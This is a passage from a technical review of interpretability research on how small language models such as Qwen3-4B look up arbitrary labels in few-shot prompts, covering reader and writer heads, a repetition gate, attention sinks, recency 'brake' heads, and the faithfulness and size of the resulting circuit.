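query is a complaint  ->  read both "bar" slots  ->  answer "bar"
```

A head computes a slot's key and value separately, so it can use the sentence's class to set how much attention the slot gets while passing on only the label.

If this is right, swapping the two labels throughout the prompt should affect the answer through the values. Gao and Gao ran Qwen3-4B on the original prompt but replaced the values at the label tokens, in layers 21 to 29 only, with those from the swapped prompt. This produced 86 per cent of the full effect of the swap. In the eight heads that distinguished the classes most sharply, replacing the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while replacing the keys raised it by 0.56. Heads in this model share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in these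 layers accounted for about half of the effect.

Changing a sentence should instead act through the keys. If "The waiter was rude" becomes "The waiter was kind", the first label is still "bar", but its key now encodes "compliment", so a complaint no longer matches it. Patching the label tokens reproduced about four fifths of the effect of such a change, but that can't confirm the role of the keys by itself, because the preprint's text describes the patch as replacing the keys while its table of effects lists keys and values together. When the two were replaced separately in the same eight heads, replacing the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats and replacing the values raised it by 0.10. This clearly points to the keys, but these eight heads account for only about a fifth of the full effect.

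The class is almost the only thing the slot stores about its sentence that affects the answer. In Gao and Gao's control, which used a different sentence of the same class and length, none of the patches they tried moved the margin by more than 0.06 nats. The slot might still store other things about the sentence, such as its subject or particular words.

About twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class at the label token. Each attends from that token to the words of the sentence it labels. In the outline of Cho and colleagues, the information passes through the arrow first. This difference may help explain why blocking the link from arrow to label did so little harm. The writer heads all add to the same direction in the residual stream, positively for one class and negatively for the other, whichever label follows the sentence.

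No single writer head accounts for more than 5 per cent of the effect. The top twenty together account for 64 to 92 per cent, but ablating six of them does no more harm than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Spreading the effect over several layers may itself help. In SmolLM3-3B, Gao and Gao added the class direction to the slots by hand, on prompts where the model hadn't formed usable keys. Adding it at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, and dividing the same amount among four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the total amount reduced the gain to 0.20 at one layer but increased it to 0.69 across four. They suggest that each layer reshapes what the previous ones wrote, and that a single large addition bypasses this process.

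### How much attention the matching slots get

About ninety reader heads in the upper layers do the lookup. The last arrow carries its own code for the query's class. The readers' attention queries compare this code with the keys in the slots. Each reader then divides its attention among all the positions in the prompt, including the attention sink at the first position.

How much goes to the matching slots follows from the softmax. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the weights, so one score can be set to zero for convenience. Suppose that:

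- the prompt has *N* slots, and *n_m* of them match the query's class;
- each matching slot has a score of *L*, and each of the others has a score of 0;
- the sink has a score of *L_sink*;
- the exponentials for all the remaining tokens add up to *n_rest*.

The matching slots then contribute *n_m e^L* to the sum of exponentials that the softmax divides by. The other slots contribute *N − n_m*, because *e*⁰ = 1. The share of attention on the matching slots, *m*, is:

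```
                       n_m e^L
m = ─────────────────────────────────────────
     n_m e^L + (N − n_m) + n_rest + e^(L_sink)
```

The sentence prompt has four slots, of which two match. Here is the calculation with invented scores, first with a high score for the sink and then with a lower one:

```
                                  L_sink = 4    L_sink = 0.75
matching slots      2 × e^1.5        8.96           8.96
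other slots         2 × 1            2.00           2.00
remaining tokens    n_rest           2.00           2.00
sink                e^(L_sink)      54.60           2.12
                                    ─────          ─────
total                               67.56          15.08

m = 8.96 / total                     0.13           0.59
```

In both columns, a matching slot gets about 4.5 times as much attention as a non-matching one, but in the first column the sink gets four fifths of the head's attention. If every slot's label counts equally, the net support for "bar" is the attention on the "bar" slots minus the attention on the "foo" slots. It rises from 0.10 in the first column to 0.46 in the second. Lowering the sink's score can therefore strengthen the answer without improving the match.

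The formula is algebraically exact if the scores within each group are equal. To test whether one set of constants describes a real head as the prompt changes, Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations divided among two, three, four or six classes. The fit can't separate *n_rest* from *e^(L_sink)*, because only their sum affects *m*. In Qwen3-4B, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of the 140 heads that put at least 3 per cent of their attention on slots. That margin is easy to meet for the many heads that put only a few hundredths of their attention there, but demanding for the most selective heads, which put 0.6 to 0.8 on the matching slots when there were two classes.

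They then used the same constants to predict attention on prompts with only one slot per class. The median error was 0.07, and 69 per cent of heads were within 0.1. The constants did not carry over to longer prompts, so the formula holds at best for prompts of a given length.

### A signal that a label has repeated

Most text contains no demonstrations, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would often be wrong. According to Gao and Gao, the lookup switches on when some label has appeared more than once in the prompt. Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six.

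More demonstrations would help in any case, so these figures alone don't show that repetition matters. But the model could also retrieve a label that appeared only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeated. To isolate the effect, Gao and Gao compared prompts with the same sentences and different labels, like these:

```
Labels repeat:
The waiter was rude -> bar
A lovely evening with friends -> foo
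The train was late again -> bar
The garden looked wonderful -> foo
I would not go back there ->

Every label appears once:
The waiter was rude -> bar
A lovely evening with friends -> foo
The train was late again -> vex
The garden looked wonderful -> baz
I would not go back there ->
```

When no label repeated, Qwen3-4B answered with a label only 10 per cent of the time. At the last arrow, a single direction in the residual stream separated the two kinds of prompt. Prompts with repeated labels had a value of about +18 along this direction, and prompts without them about −21. Gao and Gao call the direction the gate. It is perpendicular to the direction that holds the class in the slots. They describe the path from the labels to the readers as follows:

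1. Sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from each label to earlier copies of it, and mark the label as repeated. They resemble the heads in GPT-2 small that detect a second mention of "John".
2. In layers 20 to 23, other heads attend evenly to all the slots and collect these marks at the last arrow, forming the gate signal.
3. The signal changes the readers' attention queries so that the sink gets a lower score.

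The last step makes sense because the signal is at the last arrow, and the keys of the slots and the sink come from other positions. The gate can't change those keys, so it can redirect a reader's attention only through the reader's own attention query. If *g* is the gate vector, and one leaves out normalisation and the encoding of positions, adding it changes the sink's score relative to a matching slot's by:

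```
change in (L_sink − L) = (W_Q g) · (k_sink − k_match) / √d
```

Gao and Gao added the gate direction to prompts without repeated labels, scaled to the usual difference between prompts with and without them. In three strong readers, the sink's score relative to a matching slot's fell by 1.75, 3.25 (the same drop as in the worked example) and 3.65. Random directions of the same length changed this relative score by no more than 0.2. The preference for matching over non-matching slots rose by only 0.34 to 0.48, so the gate mainly shifts attention away from the sink.

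The evidence for the earlier steps is less complete. Ablating the sixteen duplicate-token heads on prompts with repeated labels reduced the gate signal from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to its value when nothing repeats. Ablating random sets of sixteen heads changed it by less than 1. Gao and Gao say they don't know where the other half of the signal comes from. They report that ablating the duplicate-token heads in a later experiment reduced the signal only from 18 to 13. They don't explain the difference, so these heads may account for less than half of the signal.

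Ablating the duplicate-token heads also affects individual readers differently. Head 11 in layer 29, one of the sharpest readers, originally put 21 per cent of its attention on the sink when labels repeated and 91 per cent when none did. The ablation raised its figure on repeated-label prompts from 21 to 40 per cent. In two other readers, it did not increase attention to the sink at all.

In the most direct test of the gate's route, only a quarter to a third of its effect on the answer clearly passed through the attention queries of twenty readers. Gao and Gao first ablated the duplicate-token heads. Adding the gate signal to prompts without repeated labels then raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When they removed the signal from only the readers' queries, the gain fell to 0.43. With twice the signal, the same removal reduced the gain from 0.90 to 0.61. Removing a random direction made no difference.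 Removing the signal from the MLPs' inputs did not reveal a second route. The rest of the effect may pass through many other heads that each respond weakly, or through the same readers in a way that this test misses.

When the duplicate-token heads were working normally, adding the signal once to prompts without repeated labels raised the margin in Qwen3-4B by only 0.25 nats, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.14 to 0.62. Adding twice as much raised it by 0.78 nats. The margin compares only the two labels, so it may understate the gate's effect. On these prompts the model already slightly preferred the right label but rarely produced any label.

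### What a reader gets from the sink

The idea that a head attends to the first token until it is needed predates this account. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) found this behavior in a small transformer trained partly to copy earlier tokens. A head attended to the first token by default and became active only on trigger tokens that called for copying. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the geometry of the values, a head can switch off completely only by attending entirely to the first token.

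A head can attend to the sink and add nothing only if the sink's value is zero or close to it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) proves this for a head that puts all its attention on the sink, and reports that small models trained to ignore some inputs learn a sink with a value near zero. It also describes another kind of sink, which has a value as large as those of other tokens and passes information to the rest of the sequence.

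The sink in Qwen3-4B seems to carry information. The model adds no special token at the start of a prompt, so the sink is the first word. When Gao and Gao set the sink's value to zero in the reader layers, the margin fell by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeated labels and by only 0.03 on prompts with them. This fits the gate, because readers attend to the sink more when no label repeats. But replacing the value with one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. When the gate is closed, the readers copy something from the first word, and later layers are sensitive to what it is.

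### Heads that hold back the latest label

A lookup should not depend on the order of its entries, but reordering the demonstrations changes Qwen3-4B's margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. Averaged over prompts, the order makes no difference. The order matters on single prompts partly because the readers' score for a slot rises by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first slot to the last, so the last gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention as the first, other things being equal.

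Earlier studies also traced this recency bias to attention. Cho and colleagues found that the model represents two sentences more similarly when they are close together in the prompt, so labels near the query look like better matches. Yu and Ananiadou attributed the bias to how the model encodes position. Removing the effect of position from the heads they had identified reduced the bias by 17 per cent.

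Gao and Gao also identify twenty-four heads, which they call brakes, that work against the bias. The brakes are in layers 22 to 34 and lower the logit of the label that appeared most recently. Without them, the model tends to prefer whichever label came last. Removing them raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for removing twenty-four random heads from the same layers.

Besides cancelling the preference for the last label, the brakes must weaken the right label in general, because removing them nearly tripled the average margin. If they only cancelled that preference, and the last label is right about as often as it is wrong, removing them should help on some prompts, hurt on others, and leave the average roughly where it was. Perhaps they suppress any label that other heads are copying. Gao and Gao compare them to heads in earlier studies that suppress copied words.

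It isn't clear how training produces the brakes. Gao and Gao predicted that training on longer lists of demonstrations would strengthen them, because recency does more harm there. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on prompts with many demonstrations and another on prompts with few, for 400 steps each, training only small matrices added to the model. Removing the brakes afterwards raised the margin by 1.32 nats in the first copy and 1.44 in the second, so the prediction failed. In both copies, removing the readers did about three times as much harm as it had before fine-tuning.

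### When one demonstration is wrong

If the second complaint in the sentence prompt had the label "foo", the two slots for complaints would hold different labels, and a lookup would have no good way to choose between them. With more demonstrations, the most common label should usually win, because the readers add up the labels from all the matching slots. Favoring the last slot by a factor of 2.3 could change the result when the labels are almost evenly split, but couldn't by itself let one wrong label outweigh seven right ones.

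Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that a single wrong demonstration can do a good deal of damage, though on rather different tasks. In one, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation a question mark stood for:

```
2 ? 9 = 11
5 ? 4 = 9
6 ? 3 = 18
7 ? 1 = 8
4 ? 5 =
```

Three demonstrations show addition and one shows multiplication, so the right answer is 9. The other task was to learn the meanings of invented words. Jiao and colleagues tested four models with up to eight demonstrations. One wrong demonstration reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, and accuracy fell even when the other seven of eight were right. The models were using the wrong demonstration, not just making random errors because of it. On the arithmetic task, when the wrong demonstration turned a right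 answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B's new answer followed the wrong rule 81 per cent of the time.

To see where this happens, Jiao and colleagues trained classifiers to detect each rule in the residual stream. The classifiers could detect both the majority rule and the minority rule from the early and middle layers on, but the models' confidence in their answer became high only in the late layers. The researchers then looked for two kinds of attention head: "vulnerability heads" and "susceptible heads". Vulnerability heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attend heavily to particular positions and change their output a lot when the demonstration there is wrong. Susceptible heads, mostly in the late layers, lose much of their support for the right rule when one demonstration contradicts it.

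Removing either kind of head helped. On the arithmetic task, removing five to ten heads gave a relative improvement of up to 11.1 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B, 10.3 per cent in Qwen3-0.6B and 1.9 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Removing random heads made performance slightly worse in every model. Removing vulnerability heads also made the damage depend less on where the wrong demonstration was, reducing the variance between positions by 12 to 23 per cent.

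Gao and Gao connect this to their own work, and describe the brakes as the heads that determine which of two recent labels wins. Neither team has tested whether the brakes are the same heads as the susceptible heads that Jiao and colleagues describe. Jiao and colleagues name two susceptible heads in Qwen3-4B, head 29 in layer 30 and head 5 in layer 31. Neither is among the five strongest brakes that Gao and Gao list for the base version of that model. The functions also differ, since a susceptible head gives too much weight to a minority rule, while a brake lowers the most recent label even when every demonstration is right.

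Models may also use different mechanisms for the different tasks. In the arithmetic task, every correct demonstration shows the same rule, so the model doesn't need to match the query to demonstrations of its own class. The models also reasoned step by step before they answered, and could have considered the odd example explicitly. Repeating the experiment on the sentence prompt, with one wrong label and the answer as the next token, would test the lookup better.

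Meaningful labels give the model some protection against wrongly labelled examples. Cho and colleagues found that information about a sentence is easier to recover from its label token when the label fits the sentence. Information about a glowing review is therefore harder to recover if the review is labelled "negative" than if it is labelled "positive". They suggest this is one reason wrong labels often do little harm in ordinary classification. "Foo" and "bar" have no meaning that could conflict with the sentence, so they don't provide this protection.

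### Building the circuit

Gao and Gao also checked that these parts are enough to produce the behaviour, by setting the weights of a small transformer by hand. The transformer has three attention layers and no MLPs. The first layer contains the writers and a head that detects repeated labels. The second collects the repeat signal at the last arrow, and the third contains the readers.

The model behaves much as the account predicts. When no label repeats, the readers put 67 per cent of their attention on the sink, and the margin is 0.24 nats. Adding the gate signal moves their attention off the sink and raises the margin to 0.73. When labels repeat, the margin is 0.83. Removing the repeat detector lowers it to 0.39, and adding the signal back restores it to 0.84. Removing the signal from the readers' queries lowers it to 0.39 again, and removing the writers reduces it to zero.

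In the constructed model, the gate works entirely through the readers' queries, because Gao and Gao built it that way. But in Qwen3-4B, the last of the gate tests traced no more than a third of the gate's effect to those queries. The construction shows that the mechanism can work, but it gives little evidence about whether training would produce it.

To test that, they trained transformers with 3.4 million parameters from scratch on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" was three word tokens that shared exactly one of eight hidden classes. The label tokens changed from prompt to prompt, so the model couldn't memorise what they meant. Each prompt had two to six demonstrations.

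The models learned the task abruptly, after 8,000 to 30,000 training steps, and ended with margins near 10 nats. They developed slots and readers, and one or two readers in the last layer did most of the reading. But they developed no gate, whether all the training prompts contained repeated labels or only half did. The models answered both kinds of prompt equally well, and no direction at the last arrow reliably distinguished the two.

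Gao and Gao realised that these models had no reason to develop one. Even when no label repeated, the demonstrations always gave the right answer, so looking it up always worked. They therefore changed the training data for prompts in which no label repeated. The right answer to these prompts became a random label that wasn't in the demonstrations, so copying from the prompt was always a mistake. Prompts with repeated labels worked as before.

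Four of the five models trained this way learned the task, and all four developed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they didn't. Gao and Gao then pushed the residual stream at the last arrow along the gate direction to make each kind of prompt look like the other. The table gives the margins in nats. The numbers in brackets are for a random push of the same size.

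| Model | Labels repeat | Labels repeat, pushed towards "no repeat" | No label repeats | No label repeats, pushed towards "repeat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 0.7 (7.0) | 1.8 | 1.8 (1.5) |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1.1 (5.8) | 2.3 | 8.0 (1.8) |
| 3 | 8.7 | 8.1 (7.1) | 2.0 | 4.0 (0.9) |
| 4 | 8.7 | 7.3 (8.2) | 2.0 | 2.9 (1.9) |

The direction clearly controlled the lookup in some models. It closed the gate in the first model, both closed it and opened it partway in the second, and opened it partway in the third. In the fourth, which trained for half as long as the others, it had little more effect than a random push. So the direction is part of the signal that opens the gate, but in most of these models it isn't the whole signal.

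The new training data required the models to treat the two kinds of prompt differently, so some internal signal of this kind was bound to appear. The more informative result is that models trained without that pressure formed no gate, even though they had the same architecture and still built slots and readers. Gao and Gao think that pretrained models face a similar pressure, because in ordinary text, labels that never repeat are poor evidence of a consistent rule. They haven't measured how often copying such a label would be a mistake in real training data, or changed that data to see whether the gate disappears.

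## How many heads does the circuit need, and how complete is it?

Removing about two per cent of a model's attention heads can badly damage its few-shot learning, but keeping the label lookup working takes many more. With only 79 of its 1,152 heads running normally at the end of the prompt, Qwen3-4B keeps about 60 per cent of its margin on arbitrary labels. Gao and Gao's final set for this model has 189 heads, or 16 per cent of the total. Their sets for the other two models are proportionally larger, with 163 of 672 heads (24 per cent) in Llama-3.2-3B and 122 of 576 (21 per cent) in SmolLM3-3B. Sets this large are hard to reconcile with the circuit hypothesis, which Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* as the claim that small subnetworks perform most of the computation behind a model's capabilities.

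### Breaking a behaviour takes fewer heads than reproducing it

The two per cent figure comes from Yin and Steinhardt, who tested necessity by removing the heads with the highest FV scores and measuring how far accuracy fell. Gao and Gao tested sufficiency by keeping a set of heads and removing the rest. Both results can hold in the same model. Suppose five heads compute the query's class, and a hundred others each use it to add 0.01 nats to the right label. Removing the five eliminates the whole 1-nat margin, but keeping only those five also leaves the model with no margin.

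Similarly, in Qwen3-4B, removing twenty readers, fewer than two per cent of its heads, lowered the margin by more than its average value on twelve-demonstration prompts. But the 79-head set, which includes those readers, falls well short of the intact model. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test sufficiency. Even if they had, their figure wouldn't predict the size of a lookup circuit, because they relied mostly on tasks like antonyms.

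### What the test leaves intact

Gao and Gao began with 67 heads they had identified in earlier experiments: writers, duplicate-token heads, the heads that collect the repeat signal, the two query heads, readers, brakes, and the late heads that turn the readers' output into logits. They kept these and replaced every other head's output with a reference value.

They did this only at the last arrow. At every other position, all 1,152 heads ran normally, so the model still computed each demonstration's class and stored it at the label token. The test therefore covers how the model reads the slots, but not how it fills them. The kept set includes the writers, but they act at the label tokens, so a mistake in the list of writers would hardly affect the result.

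Gao and Gao also kept the late MLPs. In a separate test with arbitrary labels, removing the MLPs outside that late group worsened the result by 1.1 nats, so even the reading step needs more than the named heads. The test of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small also left the MLPs running, but it was stricter because it replaced the other heads at every position.

### The replacement value can decide the result

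When Gao and Gao replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ordinary text, the circuit seemed to do nothing. On prompts with the labels "foo" and "bar", the margin fell from 0.55 nats to −0.88 when they kept the named heads, −0.79 when they kept a random set of the same size, and −0.81 when they kept none. Because this test didn't distinguish the circuit from random heads, it can't be used to judge either. The averages were about 2.5 times as far from the heads' own outputs as averages over the test prompts were. Gao and Gao conclude that replacing a thousand heads' outputs with them produced a residual stream unlike any the late layers had processed.

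Averaging over the test prompts solved that problem, but the prompts also had to match in their labels. Gao and Gao stored each prompt several times in a row with different labels, and at first took the replacement from the next prompt on the list. Sometimes that prompt had the opposite mapping, which made the circuit look worse. Other times it had the same sentences and mapping but another pair of invented labels, so the heads that were meant to be removed still carried information about the right class, which made the circuit look better.

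The second error affected one of the main results. On "foo" and "bar", the 79-head circuit had seemed to exceed the intact model's margin by 0.49 nats. With a replacement from a different prompt that used the same labels, it fell short by 0.28 nats. The error could have gone unnoticed because it raised some results and lowered others, so they didn't all look suspiciously good. Gao and Gao corrected all such comparisons in the preprint and describe the mistake in an appendix.

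These are the corrected margins in nats, with replacements from other prompts that used the same label pair:

| Heads kept at the last arrow | Labels "quil" and "zorp" | Labels "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 189-head set | 2.40 | 1.44 |
| 79-head set | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Random set of about 79 | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| None | 0.19 | −0.14 |

The figure of "about 60 per cent" for the 79 heads is rough. They keep 59 per cent of the margin for one label pair and 49 per cent for the other, or 77 and 60 per cent with averages as the replacement. The 95 per cent interval for the shortfall on "foo" and "bar" is also wide, from 0.09 to 0.50 nats, so the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to more than four fifths. The comparison with random heads is more secure, because random heads keep almost nothing.

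### When the circuit does better than the model

The 189-head set produces more than twice the margin of the whole model. Gao and Gao explain that the late heads outside the set mostly reduce the margin, so removing them raises it. They regard the circuit as complete within the layers where the lookup takes place, because removing the remaining heads in those layers no longer lowers the margin.

The faithfulness test used for GPT-2 small also counts it as a gap when a circuit outperforms the intact model. On "foo" and "bar", the gap is 0.89 nats for the 189-head circuit, 0.28 for the 79-head circuit, and 0.69 when no heads are kept. By that standard, the larger circuit is less faithful than an empty one, even though it contains enough heads to retrieve the right label. The larger circuit explains how the model gets the answer better than it explains why the model's preference for that answer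 is so weak.

The same happens in the other models, though less evenly. SmolLM3's 122 heads exceed the intact margin by 1.01 nats on "quil" and "zorp" and 0.87 on "foo" and "bar". Llama's 163 exceed it by 0.75 on the first pair and by only 0.03 on the second.

"Complete" also has a weaker meaning here than in the GPT-2 small study. Gao and Gao removed the leftover heads one group of layers at a time, and checked that the named groups had similar effects on new prompts. Neither check compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both, as the GPT-2 small study did. Gao and Gao also didn't run that study's minimality test, and report only that no single reader or brake is necessary in the intact model. The largest loss from removing one head was 0.14 nats, for a query head, and the largest for a reader was 0.09.

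### How the set grew

Twelve of the 79 heads came from a search through layers 0 to 27. Gao and Gao removed the heads one at a time at the last arrow, on 144 prompts. In layers 20 to 27, they found eight unnamed heads whose individual removal lowered the margin by more than 0.03 nats, with an interval that excluded zero. Four attended mainly to the label slots, so they were readers that the original ranking had missed. Two attended to the query sentence, and two to the demonstrations' arrows. Removing all the unnamed heads in these layers lowered the margin on "quil" and "zorp" by 0.67 nats before this search and by 0.10 nats after it.

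The search of the first twenty layers was less successful. Of 640 heads, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 nats. Gao and Gao added the four with the largest effects to the circuit, which made almost no difference. Removing the rest of these layers together still lowered the margin by about 0.3 nats on "quil" and "zorp". Gao and Gao describe this remainder as the sum of hundreds of tiny effects that they can't separate, and treat it as the circuit's input. This boundary is reasonable, but it leaves part of how the model recognises the query's class unexplained.

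Removing heads one at a time can also miss those that matter only in combination. When Gao and Gao removed the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23 together, it worsened performance by 0.36 nats, but the heads' individual effects added up to only 0.01. Some heads that individually hurt performance stopped doing so once the others were removed. The final 110 heads came from further searches on prompts with meaningful labels, which use more readers and brakes than prompts with invented labels do.

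### Why one head can't write the whole answer

Gao and Gao explain these numbers mainly by arguing that each head can contribute only a little to the output. The margin depends on how far the residual stream at the last arrow extends along a direction *w* that separates the logits of the two labels. Because the stream is a sum, each head's direct contribution is the part of its output along *w*.

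Suppose a head puts a share *m* of its attention on slots with one label, and the values for the two labels differ by Δ*v*. The part of its output that distinguishes the labels is then *m W_O* Δ*v*, where *W_O* is the head's output matrix. The final normalisation divides the stream by a scale *ρ*, so:

```
direct contribution = w · (m W_O Δv) / ρ
                    ≤ |w| × m × |W_O Δv| / ρ
```

The second line holds because the product of two vectors is largest when they point the same way. If no head can contribute more than *β*, then *k* heads can contribute at most *kβ*, so a margin *M* needs at least *M/β* heads. In Qwen3-4B, the largest direct contribution that Gao and Gao measured was 0.2 nats:

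```
margin of 1.3 nats:      1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5     at least 7 heads
change of 1.3 nats:      1.3 / 0.4 = 3.25    at least 4 heads
```

The second figure is lower because a head that adds 0.2 nats for one label can switch to adding 0.2 for the other, a change of 0.4. The margin changes by about 1.3 nats when the query switches class. The model spreads that change over more heads than the minimum, with 14 heads accounting for half of it and 46 for 80 per cent.

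The bound is correct as arithmetic, but it relies on the measured 0.2 nats. It therefore shows that many heads must write the answer given how little each one writes, but not why training kept each head's output so small. It also counts only direct writing, while a head that changes what later heads attend to can affect the answer far more than its own output suggests. The two query heads do this, and they carry 40 per cent of the effect of changing the query. The minimum of seven heads is also far below both 79 and 189.

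Gao and Gao tested one prediction of this argument. Removing the seven heads with the largest direct contributions in the last six layers should have lowered the average margin of 0.68 nats by 0.3 to 0.5. It fell by 0.16, with an interval from a drop of 0.56 to a rise of 0.24. They count this as weak support. The argument fits their small trained transformers better, since single heads there can write much more and one or two readers were enough.

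### Three loud readers don't replace seventeen

If the model needs many readers only because each one writes too little, strengthening a few should make the others unnecessary. Gao and Gao tested this by doubling the output of three strong readers. This raised the margin on "quil" and "zorp" by 0.40 nats, while doubling the output of three random heads raised it by 0.04. The readers' output therefore adds up as expected.

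Removing the other seventeen readers lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this drop to 0.46. With "foo" and "bar", the same multiplication reduced the drop only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.44. Multiplying by eight made the drop worse in both cases.

Gao and Gao conclude that the other readers carry information that these three lack, and they leave open why training spread the work this way. This weakens their claim elsewhere in the preprint that limited output is the only reason the model has so many readers. The test isn't decisive, because multiplying a head's output also multiplies everything else the head writes. At eight times their normal strength, the three readers did harm even with the other seventeen in place. But until someone gets a few readers to do the work of all twenty, we can't conclude that limited output is the only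 reason.

### Where the readers' output goes

The readers write little of the answer directly, so Gao and Gao also traced what happens to their output. They took two prompts that differed in the class of one sentence, and moved the outputs of the twenty readers at the last arrow from one to the other. On "quil" and "zorp", this carried 1.08 of the 1.80 nats that separated the two prompts, or 60 per cent. They then repeated the patch while preventing later components from responding to it:

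| What could respond to the readers | "quil" and "zorp" | "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −1.08 nats | −0.54 nats |
| Everything except attention heads in layers 30–35 | −0.81 | −0.35 |
| Everything except attention heads and MLPs in layers 30–35 | −0.39 | −0.19 |

On the first label pair, a quarter of the readers' effect on the logits passes through late attention heads, about two fifths passes through late MLPs, and the remaining third or so is direct. On the second pair, each route accounts for about a third.

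The large role of the MLPs is hard to reconcile with the experiment on the query code, in which the late MLPs opposed the signal from the two query heads. Both results can be right, because the two experiments changed different sentences and used different prompts. But the circuit describes the late MLPs only as a group, and that group probably contains several mechanisms, since it passed on the readers' output in one experiment and opposed the query's signal in the other.

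Less is known about how the gate's signal reaches the answer. Removing the signal from the readers' attention queries left two thirds or more of its effect unexplained. In a follow-up run, the unexplained share was about half. Adding the signal raised the margin by 0.34 nats, and removing it from the twenty readers' queries reduced that gain to 0.18. Removing it from the queries of every head in layers 23 to 35 gave the same result. The missing half is therefore less likely to pass through other heads that each respond weakly, unless those heads pick up the signal through their keys or values.

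### What evidence justifies naming a head's role?

Counting heads is easier than establishing what each one does. Gao and Gao assigned roles to the eight heads they found in layers 20 to 27 mainly from where the heads attend and how much removing them hurts performance. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows how far this general kind of evidence can mislead.

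The study distinguishes four findings about a head:

1. Removing the head damages the behaviour.
2. A simple classifier can read the task from the head's output.
3. After the head is removed, restoring its original output on the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Moving its output into a prompt that asks for a different operation makes the model perform the first prompt's operation.

Only the fourth shows that the head carries a reusable instruction. Quirke tested three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times.

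The clearest case is arithmetic with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, and by at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. For the leading head, restoring its output on the prompt's tokens reversed 82 per cent of the damage. This head was carrying something general about the prompt rather than an instruction to add. When Quirke moved its output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, the log-probability of the first prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, compared with 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same operation.

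None of the heads that Quirke reports in detail passed the fourth test. In eight cases, restoring a head or group of heads on the prompt's tokens repaired most of the damage, but moving the output to another prompt failed. Five of these transfers had almost no effect or lowered the answer they should have raised, and the other three had about the same effect as the controls. The full test covered only about eight of the fifteen combinations of model and question type.

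These failures don't rule out a head that carries a portable instruction. The same general method recovered a known function vector in Qwen, which raised success on comparison prompts from 26.7 to 80 per cent when the prompt left the task open. The function vector never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, so Quirke hasn't shown that the method could detect a head that overrides an explicit request. Hendel and colleagues got task vectors to override contrary demonstrations, but they used a stronger intervention, replacing the whole residual stream at one position.

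Gao and Gao cite this work and use a similar control. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class barely changes the answer, so their patches don't simply move general information about the prompt. Their evidence for the query heads is also stronger than removal alone would provide, because moving those heads' output from a prompt with the other class shifts the answer in the expected direction. But the two prompts differ by only one sentence, which is a much smaller change of context than a new task, and most of the 189 heads haven't had even this test individually.

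A circuit can also perform well in isolation without working the way it does in the full model. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that pruning can produce a circuit that does well even on a nonsense task, and that a component can play a different role in the pruned model. Gao and Gao didn't train their circuit to fit the task, and random sets of heads did badly, so the first problem is less of a concern. The second could still apply, because their 189-head circuit favors the right label more strongly than the full model does.

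### Whether "circuit" is the right word

Another LessWrong post, *What if not circuits?* (2026), objects to the concept of a circuit. As Gao and Gao summarise it, the term combines three separate claims: that a few components produce the behaviour (sparsity), that these components can be located (localisability), and that they form distinct parts (modularity). A behaviour might satisfy one and not the others.

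Gao and Gao reply that sparsity varies from step to step. Small groups of heads determine the query's class and detect repeated labels, while the writers, readers and brakes are populations in which no single head is necessary. They argue that a population still counts as part of a circuit if it reads and writes specific directions. They also argue that researchers should report, for each step, whether a few heads or many perform it.

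Describing the circuit as populations of heads is a good answer on sparsity and more informative than a single head count. It also makes the circuit harder to refute, because any new heads that a search finds can be added to a population, as happened with the readers and brakes. The claim then depends on the directions being specific. The evidence for this is strong for the query heads, whose output lies mostly in directions that the readers respond to. It is weaker for the gate signal, which has only 10 to 11 per cent of its energy in such directions, compared with 3.3 per cent for a random subspace.

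The reply is a weaker defense of modularity. The amplification test showed that the readers aren't interchangeable, and the late MLPs don't have one clear job. Gao and Gao can say roughly where the lookup happens and what information it uses, but they can't yet separate the 189 heads into parts that each do one thing.

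## Do the same heads serve different tasks?

Closely related tasks often share heads, but there is little evidence that one small set of heads handles all few-shot learning. The question covers three possibilities, and evidence for one doesn't establish the others. The same heads might matter on two tasks, so that removing them harms both. The model might run the same algorithm on different heads. Or two circuits might share only a type of head, such as one that attends to the previous token, and otherwise work differently.

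### Which heads matter in OPT-66B

The broadest comparison across tasks is from 2022, on a model that is now old. Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, studied OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 4,608 attention heads. They used 14 tasks, including science questions, commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. Removing each head in turn on every task would have taken too long, so they estimated its importance from gradients:

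```
importance = average over prompts of | a · ∂loss/∂a |

a    = the head's output
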